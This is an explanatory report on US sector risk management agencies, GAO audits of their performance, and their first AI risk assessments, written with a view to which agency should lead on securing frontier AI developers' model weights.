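# Sector risk management agencies in the United States and the choice of a lead agency for AI developers

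## What a sector risk management agency does, and where AI developers stand

Private companies own most of the power plants, pipelines, telephone networks and banks the United States depends on. The federal government sorts these and other essential industries and services into 16 critical infrastructure sectors and assigns at least one federal agency to each, called a sector risk management agency, or SRMA (before 2021, a "sector-specific agency"). The SRMA keeps in touch with the sector's companies, studies the dangers they face, passes on warnings and helps them prepare for attacks, accidents and natural disasters.

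Artificial intelligence is not one of the 16 sectors. Yet foreign states have good reason to steal model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier AI developers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. No agency holds the SRMA role for these companies as AI developers, and there is some disagreement in Washington about which one should.

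### The sectors and their agencies

Congress wrote the legal definition of critical infrastructure shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the definition reflects the counterterrorism concerns of its time because it starts from particular assets and ranks them by the damage their loss would do. Officials found this approach hard to apply. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began a national database with 160 key assets in 2003, and by 2006 it had 77,069, including petting zoos and water parks.

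Sectors are a coarser tool because they cover whole industries. The current list dates from April 30, 2024, when the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22; Biden, 2024) assigned the sectors as shown below.

| SRMA | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
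| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security and the Department of Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Department of Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Department of the Treasury | Financial services |
| Department of Agriculture and the Department of Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
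| Department of Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a component of DHS, does the work for the eight sectors that DHS leads alone. CISA is also the national coordinator for all 16 sectors. As coordinator, it keeps an unpublished list of "systemically important entities", the organizations whose failure would do the widest damage, and the government uses the list to decide whom to help first.

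The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published two different totals for the number of SRMAs. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), published in February, counts nine. A September report with the same main title, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), counts "CISA and 12 other agencies", or thirteen. The agencies had not changed in between. The lower figure treats each department as one agency, while the higher one counts components separately. DHS alone has four components involved: CISA, the Transportation Security Administration, the Coast Guard and the Federal Protective Service. Counting those four instead of DHS raises the total from nine to twelve. The thirteenth is probably a body such as the Food and Drug Administration, which answered some of GAO's questions on food and agriculture, or the Department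 of Education, which leads on schools within the government facilities sector.

If the Commerce Department or the Energy Department were the lead agency for AI developers, in practice one office inside it would do the work, using that office's staff and budget.

### Six duties

A presidential directive of 2013 gave the agencies four duties. Congress then put the role on a firmer footing in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, which expanded those four and added risk assessment and emergency preparedness. As GAO set them out, the six are these:

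- Sector coordination. The agency is the sector's everyday contact in the federal government, chairs the council of government bodies concerned with the sector, and takes part in councils that span several sectors.
- Incident management. It supports the response and the restoration of service during and after a security incident, and supports CISA when CISA helps the victims of a cyberattack.
- Risk management. It runs programs that help owners and operators find and reduce their weaknesses, and it recommends security measures.
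- Information sharing. It helps companies get the intelligence they need, works out with the Director of National Intelligence what that is, and keeps CISA informed of threats and weaknesses in the sector.
- Risk assessment. It identifies and ranks the risks to the sector, physical and digital, and feeds the results into national assessments led by DHS.
- Emergency preparedness. It helps to write plans for disasters and attacks, and runs or joins exercises to test them.

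Agencies must do most of this in coordination with the director of CISA. The statute uses verbs like "assist," "recommend," "facilitate," "support" and "share," and none of the six duties gives an agency the power to make a company do anything.

Much of the contact runs through paired coordinating councils. The SRMA chairs the government council, and the owners, operators and trade associations organize and govern their own. A legal framework had let the two sides talk in confidence since 2006. DHS ended it in March 2025, which drew a backlash from experts and infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). By the start of July 2026, CISA had formed a successor, ANCHOR-CI (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

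### An SRMA is not a regulator

An SRMA can give orders to the companies in its sector only when some other law grants it that power. GAO noted that several SRMAs also regulate their sectors and can demand certain kinds of information in that role. Even in those sectors, companies choose whether to take part in SRMA programs and whether to provide information for them. Officials responsible for 11 of the 16 sectors told GAO that this made their work harder.

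In some sectors, the SRMA and the regulator are different agencies. DHS is the SRMA for nuclear reactors, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses them and oversees how their owners protect them. DHS is also the SRMA for communications, where the Federal Communications Commission can require the companies it regulates to protect their networks. Transportation is a mixed case, because the Transportation Security Administration and the Coast Guard are both part of DHS and can write security rules.

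NSM-22 kept this division but put more emphasis on regulation. Biden judged that voluntary measures had reduced risk over the previous decade, but not enough, and directed agencies with regulatory powers to use those powers to set minimum security requirements. SRMAs were to draft such requirements for their sectors and, if they lacked the authority to implement them, prepare a request to Congress. A Congressional Research Service (2024) brief on the memorandum highlighted this instruction and noted that the sector structure had barely changed since 2013.

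Making AI a sector would give a frontier AI developer a federal adviser and a seat on a council, but it would not require the developer to meet any security standard. To impose one, the government would have to find the authority in existing law or ask Congress for it.

### The 2024 memorandum under review

NSM-22 replaced the 2013 directive (law firm Crowell, *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements*, 2025) and was itself under review within a year. On March 18, 2025, *Executive Order 14239* (Trump, 2025) gave the National Security Advisor 180 days to review all critical infrastructure policy, explicitly including NSM-22, and recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. Its stated aims were to give more responsibility to states and localities, to replace the "all-hazards" approach with one that ranks risks, and to "move beyond information sharing to action".

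The order neither suspends nor rescinds NSM-22, though some accounts treat the memorandum as paused. A review can still delay work. In October 2022, while the Biden administration was reviewing the 2013 directive, CISA officials told GAO that they would not update the national infrastructure plan until the review was over. Officials for ten sectors were waiting for CISA's guidance before taking up some of their new duties.

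The 180-day deadline passed in September 2025. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the policy documents due under the order were still not available. One of them, the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), appeared in June, about a year late. It calls for simpler governance across the infrastructure sectors, with fewer advisory bodies, clearer roles and revised requirements for risk assessment. It does not discuss NSM-22 or change the list of sectors. The 2024 assignments therefore remain in effect, although the White House has said it wants to simplify them and has not published how.

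If the president did withdraw the memorandum, the SRMAs would still exist, because their six duties are in statute. The withdrawal would mostly affect the list of sectors and the agency assigned to each. An SRMA may get its role by law or by presidential directive, so a president could create an AI sector and name its lead agency without Congress. Under NSM-22, the Secretary of Homeland Security makes the recommendation, drawing on CISA's assessment of the existing assignments, so one of the candidates for the AI role would be advising on who should get it.

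### Where AI developers stand

Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that there were still 16 sectors in August 2026 and that AI was not among them. The article covered a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, to create an AI sector with CISA as its lead. The sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centers, chips and the platforms that deliver models to users. Designation would give the industry access to federal services, many of them free, such as help with incident response, security software and threat intelligence suited to its needs.

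Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at DHS, told Johnson that he expects at least frontier models to come under the system one day, through a new sector or an existing one such as information technology. He also expects agencies to fight over which of them leads. A new sector is far from certain, because the space and cloud computing industries have made similar arguments and neither is on the list of sectors.

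For now, AI developers fit most naturally in the information technology sector. Frontier developers make software and run it for customers over the internet, and DHS, through CISA, is already the SRMA for that sector. Other sectors also have some claim. For example, a developer that sells to the Pentagon fits the defense industrial base, which consists of suppliers to the US military and has the Defense Department as its SRMA. NSM-22 names the sectors but does not define their boundaries, so one company can reasonably belong to two of them. No existing sector has an agency assigned specifically to the security of AI models.

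The legal test for critical infrastructure may also be a poor fit for the theft of model weights, because it depends on what would happen if a system stopped working. A developer whose weights a foreign intelligence service has copied still has a working model, and the damage comes from what the thief does with the copy. Perhaps for this reason, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the nonprofit's proposal, base much of their case on dependence. They argue that so many sectors now rely on a handful of models that one attack could spread across several of them. That is a good argument for treating AI as infrastructure, but a weaker guide to who should guard the weights, because keeping a service running and keeping a secret require different skills.

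An SRMA can work on theft, since its duties cover cyber threats of every kind. Under NSM-22, it would share this work with the FBI, which leads on counterintelligence and the investigation of serious cyberattacks, and with the intelligence agencies, which collect warnings. When those agencies learn of a specific and credible threat to critical infrastructure, they are supposed to notify the FBI, CISA and the relevant SRMA, and whoever receives the warning must pass it promptly to the target. An AI developer that does not clearly belong to any sector has no relevant SRMA, so it depends on the FBI and CISA to pass on warnings.

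### Five questions for a candidate

CISA, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and the defense bodies each have something to offer AI developers, but they differ enough that comparing them on a single measure would be misleading. They can be compared using five questions.

1. What authority does it have? The SRMA role brings no power to compel, so the answer lies in the agency's other statutes: whether it can set rules, demand information or attach conditions to contracts.

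2. What technical depth does it have? The agency needs enough people who understand both AI systems and the methods of state attackers to advise a frontier developer or test its defenses. Knowledge of only one of the two would leave it dependent on the company for the other.

3. How many staff and how much money can it put to the work? Agency officials told GAO that without dedicated funds the SRMA role becomes a collateral duty, something employees do on top of their main jobs.

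4. What access does it have to intelligence and classified work? A warning is of little use if it is late or if nobody at the company may read it. One group outside the federal government told GAO that the FBI had briefed it on a cyber threat about five months after the threat was identified.

5. Do the companies trust it? Since they take part by choice, they can also stay away. A developer that reports a break-in early may be exposing itself to lawsuits, bad publicity or an investigation, and it will want to know what the agency does with the report. Here a strong answer to the question about authority can count against a candidate, because the agency best able to punish a company may be the last one the company wants to call.

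## GAO's comparison of the agencies across all sixteen sectors

The long record of existing SRMAs is the best available guide to what an agency could achieve in that role for AI developers. GAO has compared all the SRMAs on their six statutory duties once, in a review published in February 2023. Congress ordered the comparison in the 2021 act that set out those duties, requiring GAO to report on the agencies' effectiveness within two years and every four years after that for 12 years.

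GAO's first report under that order had a narrower scope, describing how the act had changed the agencies' duties, what the agencies said they were doing about them, and how CISA was helping. It is therefore a good guide to what the agencies have and do, but not to whether companies are any safer as a result.

### What the agencies told GAO

GAO sent a standard set of questions to nine agencies and got written answers covering all 16 sectors. It asked what steps each agency had taken, what difficulties it had met or expected, and whether CISA could do more to help. One analyst sorted the answers into categories, a second checked the sorting, and the two settled any disagreements by discussion. GAO counted the answers by sector and left a sector out of the count if two agencies shared it and contradicted each other.

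| What officials reported | Sectors, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| They did emergency preparedness work before the 2021 act required it | 16 |
| CISA had not yet given them guidance on the act's duties | 16 |
| They assessed risk before the act required it | 15 |
| They planned to ask for more staff or money | 13 |
| Voluntary participation by companies made their work harder | 11 |
| CISA could improve its support | 11 |
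| They were waiting for CISA's guidance before taking up some duties | 10 |
| A lack of dedicated staff or money was already a problem before the act | 6 |
| They planned new emergency preparedness work because of the act | 6 |
| They planned new risk assessment work because of the act | 5 |
| They had adapted existing work to the expanded duties | 4 |
| They tracked their own effectiveness | 1 |

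CISA answered for eight of the 16 sectors, so any count above eight must include some of CISA's. CISA seems to have given the same answers for all its sectors. If it did, the 13 sectors whose agencies planned to ask for more resources are CISA's eight and five others, and the 11 whose agencies reported voluntary participation as a problem are CISA's eight and three others. The ten sectors whose agencies were waiting for CISA's guidance would then include only two led by other agencies, with CISA waiting for its own guidance in the other eight.

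Counting this way changes which problem looks bigger. Across all sixteen sectors, voluntary participation was a problem in 11 and a lack of dedicated resources in 6. But CISA officials told GAO that their funding, including an increase for fiscal year 2022, was enough for the SRMA role, so the six sectors short of resources are probably all among the eight led by other agencies. Most of those eight therefore probably had a resource problem, while fewer than half had a problem with voluntary participation. CISA gave its answer before the wave of staff departures that began in 2025.

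Most of the complaints about voluntary participation concerned access to information. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it could not see enough of what water utilities were doing. The General Services Administration said it struggled to collect the information it needed to assess government facilities. CISA said companies did not always share its priorities when it asked them to take part in evaluations or supply data.

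Few agencies had changed much because of the act. The Energy Department and EPA said that their existing work covered the expanded duties. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) already had playbooks for responding to disasters, and Treasury and Energy already ran exercises. In most sectors, the act seems to have codified work that the agencies believed they were already doing. The exception on risk assessment was the government facilities sector, where officials said that they previously had no duty to assess risk and no authority to require anyone to answer their questions.

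The agencies wanted direction from CISA, which has been slow to provide it. The national infrastructure plan was on hold until the White House finished its review, and the documents due to follow it were delayed too. CISA officials expected to issue a template for the sector plans three to six months after the national plan, and thought the sector plans would take about another year. CISA had set no dates for its part of this work. GAO's only recommendation was that CISA set dates and keep them current, and DHS agreed.

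The recommendation was still open in January 2026. In April 2025, CISA had told GAO that work on NSM-22 had stopped during the Trump administration's policy review, and that it did not expect final guidance for the agencies before June 2026. It estimated that it would carry out the recommendation by March 31, 2027, a little over four years after GAO asked for a timetable.

### The one agency that said it measured its effect

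EPA was the only agency to say that it tracked its own effectiveness. GAO wrote only that EPA officials "stated" that they did so, but the Congressional Research Service reported in 2026 that GAO had found EPA to have procedures for it. GAO was more cautious in its appendix. In 2015 it had asked several agencies, including EPA, to develop measures of how well their cybersecurity work was going. By the end of 2022 EPA had taken some steps, but it had not finished them or shown that they would do what GAO wanted.

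Officials for nine other sectors said they collected some feedback from companies. Such feedback can show whether companies like the help they get, but a company can like a briefing and still leave its network open to attack.

The sector plans were not much help either. *Revising Public-Private Collaboration to Protect U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (Brooks, Fixler and Montgomery, 2023) reviewed the plans, which no agency had updated since 2015. The paper was written for the successor project to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to rethink the country's cyber defenses. Many of the plans appeared to be copies of a template, and several had no section on goals and metrics. The plan for the chemical sector, which CISA leads, proposed to count the tours offered and attended, the training products developed and the research gaps identified, but an agency could do well on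 all three while the sector's defenses got worse.

### Why Treasury could not track risk in finance

In September 2020, GAO found that Treasury was not tracking the financial sector's efforts to reduce cyber risk or ranking them against the sector's own goals. GAO asked Treasury to do both and to add measures of progress to the sector plan. Finance ought to be one of the easier sectors to measure, because banks have money, skilled security staff and plenty of regulators.

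Treasury generally agreed with GAO's two recommendations but doubted that it could carry them out. GAO reported in 2023 that Treasury said it had no power to make firms or their regulators share data on their efforts or how much those efforts reduced risk. Some firms wanted a legal assurance that Treasury would not pass on what they told it. Treasury also feared that firms would see more requests as another layer of regulation and trust it less. It was waiting for CISA's national plan before updating its own. By January 2023, Treasury was promising to work with the sector on metrics, but it had carried out neither recommendation.

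GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations for private companies, issued by 37 agencies and spanning nine sectors. In finance, 15 regulations require firms to report cyber incidents. Financial regulators therefore have much of the information, but Treasury, as SRMA, cannot require them to share it. Far fewer regulators collect such information from AI developers.

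### The ransomware review

In its February 2023 review, GAO mostly took the agencies' answers as given. For *Ransomware Impacts on Critical Infrastructure*, published in January 2024, it asked for documents to support their answers. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's data and systems until the victim pays. The FBI knew of 870 infrastructure organizations hit by ransomware in 2022, almost half of them in the four sectors GAO chose: critical manufacturing, energy, healthcare and transportation.

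Six agencies share the SRMA role in those sectors. GAO examined whether each had assessed the ransomware risk, knew how many companies were following recommended defenses, and had evaluated the help it provided. The recommended defenses were 69 practices published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. None of the agencies knew how widely companies in their sectors had adopted them. The results on the other two points follow.

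| Agency | Sector | Had assessed ransomware risk | Could document an evaluation of its own help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Critical manufacturing | Yes | In part |
| HHS | Healthcare and public health | Yes | In part |
| Transportation Security Administration | Transportation | Yes | In part |
| Coast Guard | Transportation | Yes | No |
| Department of Energy | Energy | Planned for early 2024 | No |
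| Department of Transportation | Transportation | No | No |

The standard for "in part" was fairly low. CISA met it by holding discussions with manufacturers, then updating some guidance and giving a ransomware briefing in response. None of the agencies had determined which kinds of help were most effective.

A "no" in the last column means the agency produced no documents, so it may have done more than it could prove. Energy said it had improved its guide to cybersecurity practices after hearing from companies, but it showed GAO neither the comments nor the changes. The Transportation Security Administration said its security directives matched 71 percent of NIST's practices, but it did not demonstrate the match, so GAO recorded zero out of 69.

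Energy's guide was the only one of the seven sets of practices used in these sectors that matched all 69 of NIST's, but the department had no evidence of what difference the guide made.

Officials said they did not track what companies did because they lacked the tools or staff, had no authority to collect the data, or did not think it was their job. Some also preferred to promote good basic security over defenses against one particular threat, which is reasonable, since many basic measures also protect against specific threats. But when GAO asked eight industry councils and information-sharing centers about NIST's ransomware practices, six either did not know them or did not name them among those their sectors used.

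The agencies could not rely on counts of attacks instead, because nobody has a full count. Victims may report to CISA, the FBI or an industry center, and many probably tell no one. A 2022 law will require infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but the rule putting it into effect was still a proposal in mid-2026.

### Progress at HHS and objections elsewhere

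HHS has made the most progress since the ransomware review, though it did not start from a strong position. At the end of 2022, six of the seven recommendations GAO had made in 2021 about how HHS coordinated cybersecurity within the department and with the healthcare sector were still open. HHS told the ransomware auditors that it collected and analyzed data on attacks, but gave them no evidence of this. It did have a 2023 study, done with the industry, in which participating hospitals reported having adopted 70.7 percent of NIST's general cybersecurity framework.

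By September 2025, HHS had shown GAO that it was tracking the adoption of ransomware defenses through a self-assessment toolkit that healthcare organizations fill in. HHS reported that adoption generally rose between 2024 and 2025, and GAO closed the recommendation. This is progress, because HHS now has a baseline that most agencies lack. However, the organizations grade themselves, and those that fill in the toolkit may be more careful than those that do not. The rise also does not establish that HHS caused it.

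Agencies had fully carried out two of the ransomware review's 11 recommendations by July 2026. One was a risk assessment that the Department of Transportation completed with DHS in October 2024. Agencies had partly carried out five more. For example, CISA had measured how far companies were meeting six of its own security goals, which correspond to eight of NIST's ransomware practices. It had also surveyed companies that use its free scans for security flaws and found that they were generally satisfied.

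The remaining four belong to Energy and Transportation, which dispute much of what GAO wants. Energy gave up on a separate study of companies' practices, citing changed priorities and resources. It also rejects the recommendation to set up routine evaluations of its help, saying it prefers practical approaches based on feedback and day-to-day work with the sector over "rigid or duplicative procedures". Transportation argues that measuring adoption would give only a snapshot, based on voluntary answers it could not verify. Its concern about the answers is reasonable, but GAO replied that even a snapshot would give the department a baseline, which is needed to tell whether adoption later improves.

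### Counting ways to share a warning

GAO's September 2023 review of threat information covered 14 agencies (the SRMAs and the FBI) and seven organizations outside the federal government. GAO identified 11 methods that the agencies used to share cyber threat information with companies. The Defense Department, the Energy Department, CISA and the FBI each used more than half of them, and the other ten agencies used fewer than half. CISA and the FBI shared information with all 16 sectors, while the rest shared it only with their own.

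This is some of the clearest evidence that the agencies differ, and it favors three of the candidates for the AI role. The review did not cover the Commerce Department because it leads no sector. But warnings can still arrive late when an agency has many methods for sharing them. The FBI was among the heaviest users of these methods, yet its briefing reached one organization about five months late.

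All 14 agencies acknowledged that they had not fully solved the problems with sharing information in their sectors. GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, define outcome measures for its plans to improve sharing. The office agreed that these measures were missing but objected to the recommendation. By December 2024, it was nevertheless working on some.

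GAO also asked CISA to examine whether the government had the right mix of central and sector-by-sector methods. CISA responded with agendas and notes from its monthly classified briefings, among other documents. These showed that the briefings took place, but CISA had not compared the briefings with the other methods or considered whether to drop any. Both recommendations remain open.

### The backlog of recommendations

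For the February 2023 review, GAO also examined the 19 reports it had issued since 2013 that dealt with the SRMAs' duties, which contained 88 recommendations. By December 2022, the agencies had carried out 27 and had yet to carry out 58. GAO did not give the status of the other three. Some of the oldest recommendations concerned measurement. In 2018, for instance, GAO had asked six departments to find ways to determine how widely their sectors used NIST's cybersecurity framework, and nearly five years later none had fully done so.

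The count of 58 is a rather rough measure of the SRMAs' performance. It includes advice to the Defense Department on grants related to climate change, and to the Federal Communications Commission, which is not an SRMA, on its hurricane recovery task force. An open recommendation can also reflect disagreement more than neglect. The Transportation Security Administration asked GAO to close two recommendations on ranking pipeline risks because it thought carrying them out would bring no significant security benefit.

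Agencies have not done better with GAO's more recent recommendations, although they have had less time to carry them out. The three reviews of 2023 and 2024 contain 14 recommendations, and GAO's latest status notes show that agencies have fully carried out two. The delays involve every candidate that is already an SRMA. CISA and Energy both have open recommendations from the ransomware review, and Defense had some in the older backlog.

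### Do the agencies vary widely?

People who study the SRMAs tend to say they vary widely. Brooks and colleagues called their performance "inconsistent at best and wholly deficient at worst". They considered Energy one of the best, described the Transportation Security Administration as improving fast from a low base, and blamed EPA and Congress for weak leadership and funding in the water sector. Their judgment deserves some weight because the Solarium Commission had recommended putting the SRMA role into law, so they had reason to want the system to look good. But they also wanted Congress to spend more on it, so they had reason to stress its failings.

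The claim about resources is well supported. CESER, the Energy Department office that does the SRMA work, received about $200 million for fiscal year 2023. EPA's water office had a handful of cybersecurity staff for nearly 70,000 utilities. A budget and a headcount are not directly comparable, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences in accounting.

The agencies also differ in which office handles the role. Brooks and colleagues report that some departments gave it to their chief information officer, who mainly manages the department's own computers, and others to an office of a few people. They found that the role worked best in an office that deals with outsiders and has access to the department's leaders.

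Energy's advantage came partly from its industry. According to one expert, energy companies had lobbied Congress to fund the department properly, which other sectors had been unable or unwilling to do. If so, an SRMA's budget may depend as much on the political influence of the companies in its sector as on the danger they face. Frontier AI developers could presumably lobby just as well if they wanted a strong agency.

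Differences in the agencies' effects are much harder to establish. The Congressional Research Service found few rigorous studies of the partnerships between agencies and companies, and those studies had mixed results. It asked whether taking part had led companies to invest more in security than they would have for business reasons alone. This is the right test, because a bank will spend heavily on security whether or not it works with Treasury.

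The academic work GAO cites is old and not very encouraging. A 2011 study found that companies based their decisions about reducing risk mainly on their own costs and benefits. Many owners believed that the government would, or should, cover the wider cost to society if a terrorist attack disabled their facilities. A 2013 study found strong communities of companies working on infrastructure protection in fewer than half of the 16 sectors. These communities were strongest where a trade association was strong and the threat was specific enough for each member to feel it. That may be a good sign for AI developers, since each has model weights that a foreign state would like to steal.

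In February 2025 the association representing state secretaries of state also praised CISA's security assessments, briefings and help with incidents in elections. But its members receive these services for free, and their praise is far from proof that the services work. DHS could easily have gathered better evidence by tracking whether companies made improvements after it surveyed their security, but in 2014 GAO told Congress that the department did not systematically record this.

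These assessments are also less independent than they look. Brooks and colleagues drew on GAO's audits and CISA's 2021 review as well as their own interviews, and the Congressional Research Service relied on GAO's 2023 review for the SRMAs' recent record. GAO in turn relied on the agencies' written answers, so the three assessments, though they agree, may rest partly on the same answers.

An agency's reputation also does not show whether it measures its own effectiveness. Energy has one of the best reputations, but it could not document any evaluation of its ransomware help and disputes that it should set up routine evaluations. The only agency that claimed to track its effectiveness was EPA, which has one of the weakest reputations. Energy's reputation probably rests on things people can see, such as its money, its exercises and the chief executives who sit on the electricity industry's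 council. These may well improve security, but nobody has shown by how much.

Even a reliable measure of each sector's security would not show how effective its agency is, because the sectors are so different. Most water systems serve fewer than 10,000 customers, and many belong to towns with little to spend on security, while large companies dominate the electricity council. If EPA and Energy swapped sectors, electricity would probably still be better defended than water. Isolating an agency's effect would require comparing companies that used its help with similar companies that did not, and none of these reviews included that comparison. SRMAs vary widely in staff, money and methods, and it is plausible but unproven that their results vary widely too.

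For this reason, the record can show which candidates for lead agency for AI developers have people, funds and channels for passing on warnings, but not which would be best at keeping a foreign state away from model weights. Ransomware attackers reveal the attack because they want to be paid, whereas a spy who copies a set of weights wants nobody to notice, so a low number of reported thefts would be little evidence that the weights were secure. There are only a few frontier developers, however, so an agency could test each one's defenses with a simulated attack and repeat the test a year later. It would learn more this way than from a survey, though the same approach would be impractical across 70,000 water utilities.

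GAO's next report on the SRMAs' effectiveness is due around January 2027, and there was no sign of it by early December 2026. In 2022 CISA told GAO that it would develop measures of how well the agencies were doing and include them in the updated national plan. Unless the agencies have such measures by the time of the next report, GAO will again have to rely largely on their own accounts of their performance.

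## The agencies' first assessments of AI risk

GAO's December audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the only direct test so far of what SRMAs know about AI. At the start of that year, the agencies each wrote an assessment of the risks AI posed to their sectors, and GAO evaluated those assessments. Because it had finished documents to review, GAO relied less on the agencies' own accounts than it had in its 2023 comparison.

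### Ninety days to assess a new technology

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, required each SRMA to assess "potential risks related to the use of AI" in its sector and to consider ways of reducing them. The agencies had to look particularly at how deploying AI might expose infrastructure to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks. They had 90 days to send their results to DHS and had to repeat the assessment every year.

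The nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections, a subsector of the government facilities sector. CISA was responsible for nine of the 17.

CISA also held a workshop in November 2023 to show the other agencies how to do the assessments, and sent them a template and a short guide in December. The template had sections for the agency's method, the uses of AI in the sector, the risks, and ways to reduce them. The guide sorted the risks into three categories: attackers using AI against infrastructure, attacks on the AI systems that infrastructure relies on, and faults in how those systems are designed or put to use.

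### What GAO looked for

GAO took six activities from federal guidance on assessing risk and checked the list with outside experts and DHS. It then graded each assessment on all six.

| Activity | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the method used | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify the potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of each risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
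| Identify measures to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match the measures to the risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

No assessment covered all six activities in full. The agencies listed more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, most often in monitoring operations, improving performance and automating routine tasks. Nearly all proposed safeguards, such as testing AI systems, keeping backups and fitting kill switches. But none worked out the level of any risk, which GAO defines as a measure of both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

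Describing the method was the only activity on which some assessments got full marks and others got partial marks. Those with full marks gave their purpose, explained their approach (reading the literature and consulting companies, for example) and named their sources. One of the two with partial marks gave its purpose, scope and approach but left out its sources and the limits of the work, so a reader could not check where its claims came from.

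Identifying risks was more demanding. GAO wanted each assessment to cover the threat, the weakness it could exploit, the likelihood of that happening, and the harm that would follow. For a water utility that uses AI to control its pumps, a full answer might name an attacker who feeds the system false sensor readings, point out that the software does not check them, estimate how likely such an attack is to work, and describe the loss of supply. Most of the assessments had everything except the estimate of likelihood. Only one included likelihood, and it must have left out something else, since none fully met the requirement.

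The omission matters because an agency that cannot say which risks are likely cannot tell companies what to fix first. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), compares a bank whose AI model sends a customer a needless fraud alert with a utility whose AI control system fails and cuts off power or water. The utility's failure is worse, but whether it deserves more of a limited budget also depends on how often each is likely to happen.

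### How much the grades can bear

The table makes the agencies' work look somewhat worse than it was, because one gap lowered their grades on several activities. An assessment that left out likelihood could not get full marks for identifying risks, and it got no credit for evaluating the level of risk. Most of the assessments did describe the harm, which is half of what is needed to evaluate the level of risk, but GAO gave no partial credit for this.

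GAO also thought that the missing levels of risk helped to explain why no agency fully matched its safeguards to its risks. This is less convincing, because an agency can say which safeguard addresses which risk without knowing how likely the risk is. In ten assessments, the agencies did not try to do this. Another assessment described the risks of using AI to run networks and mentioned strategies for keeping the networks reliable, without saying what they were.

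GAO was lenient on other activities. An assessment got full marks for identifying safeguards if it documented some, whether or not they would work. GAO checked that the required parts were present but did not judge whether the agency understood the technology, so an agency that knew little about AI could have scored well by following a good template.

### Which agency did what

GAO withheld the names of the agencies behind particular findings because the assessments might contain sensitive information. But it published how many activities each sector's assessment had covered fully, partly or not at all, and readers can work out the withheld names from these totals with a little arithmetic.

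The assessment for government facilities missed four activities. These are the only four with any misses in the table, so this must be the assessment that identified neither risks nor safeguards. Officials from that sector had told GAO that they previously had no duty to assess risk. The finance and water assessments were the two with incomplete methods. The other 14 had identical grades on five of the six activities and differed only in whether they partly matched safeguards to risks. Energy's did, Defense's did not, and four of CISA's nine did. The Commerce Department leads no sector, so it did not write an assessment.

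It would be a mistake to choose a lead agency for AI developers based on one partial grade. EPA has a tiny cybersecurity staff, yet it did as well as the Energy Department on every activity except describing its method. Energy's much larger budget may not have given it more knowledge of AI, but the grades follow the template so closely that it seems more likely the audit could not detect the difference.

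### The template, the deadline and the agencies

CISA's 2023 template and guide did not cover the likelihood of a risk, its level, or how to match safeguards to risks. No agency got full marks on the three activities that correspond to these gaps, while almost all did on the other three. Most agencies told GAO that they had followed the template, so the grades largely reflect what CISA asked for.

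The deadline made things worse because the agencies received the template in December and had less than two months to use it before the assessments were due on January 29. They seem to have spent some of that time talking to companies, since 17 of the 18 industry councils that answered GAO's questions said their agency had asked for their views.

Most agencies also said that AI was changing quickly and that they had little data on how their sectors used it. CISA officials added that there was little history for judging the risks. That point was fair in January 2024 but is weaker now. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) describes an attacker with little skill who used commercial AI services to break into poorly protected devices, and others who used AI agents to test malicious code against security products. Estimates would still be rough, because there is no widely accepted way to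 evaluate what generative AI can do for attackers or defenders.

The agencies still deserve some of the blame. NIST published its guide to risk assessment in 2012, and nearly all the agencies said they had been assessing risk for years. With that experience, they should have noticed that the template didn't call for estimates of likelihood. One agency included likelihood anyway, so the others could have too, if only by ranking risks by likelihood.

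This is a worrying sign for the AI role in particular, because whichever agency becomes the lead for AI developers will have no established template and will have to decide for itself which questions to ask.

### A recommendation two years behind

None of the nine agencies disputed GAO's findings, in contrast to the argument over ransomware. CISA had begun to fix the template before the audit came out. In August 2024 it revised the template to ask agencies to match safeguards to particular uses of AI and to put percentages or rankings on risks. The new version still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. CISA planned more guidance for November, but had not said whether it would share this with every SRMA or use it only for the sectors it leads.

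GAO's one recommendation was that DHS quickly close the remaining gaps and send the result to all the agencies. DHS agreed and promised guidance, with scores for both consequence and likelihood, by March 31, 2025. The second round of assessments was due at the end of January, two months before the promised guidance, but DHS said it had gone over the new approach at a workshop and would keep discussing it with the agencies before they submitted their assessments.

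The requirement for these assessments ended on January 20, 2025, when another executive order revoked Biden's, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile, a trade information site. The second assessments were due days later, and it is unclear whether any agency finished one.

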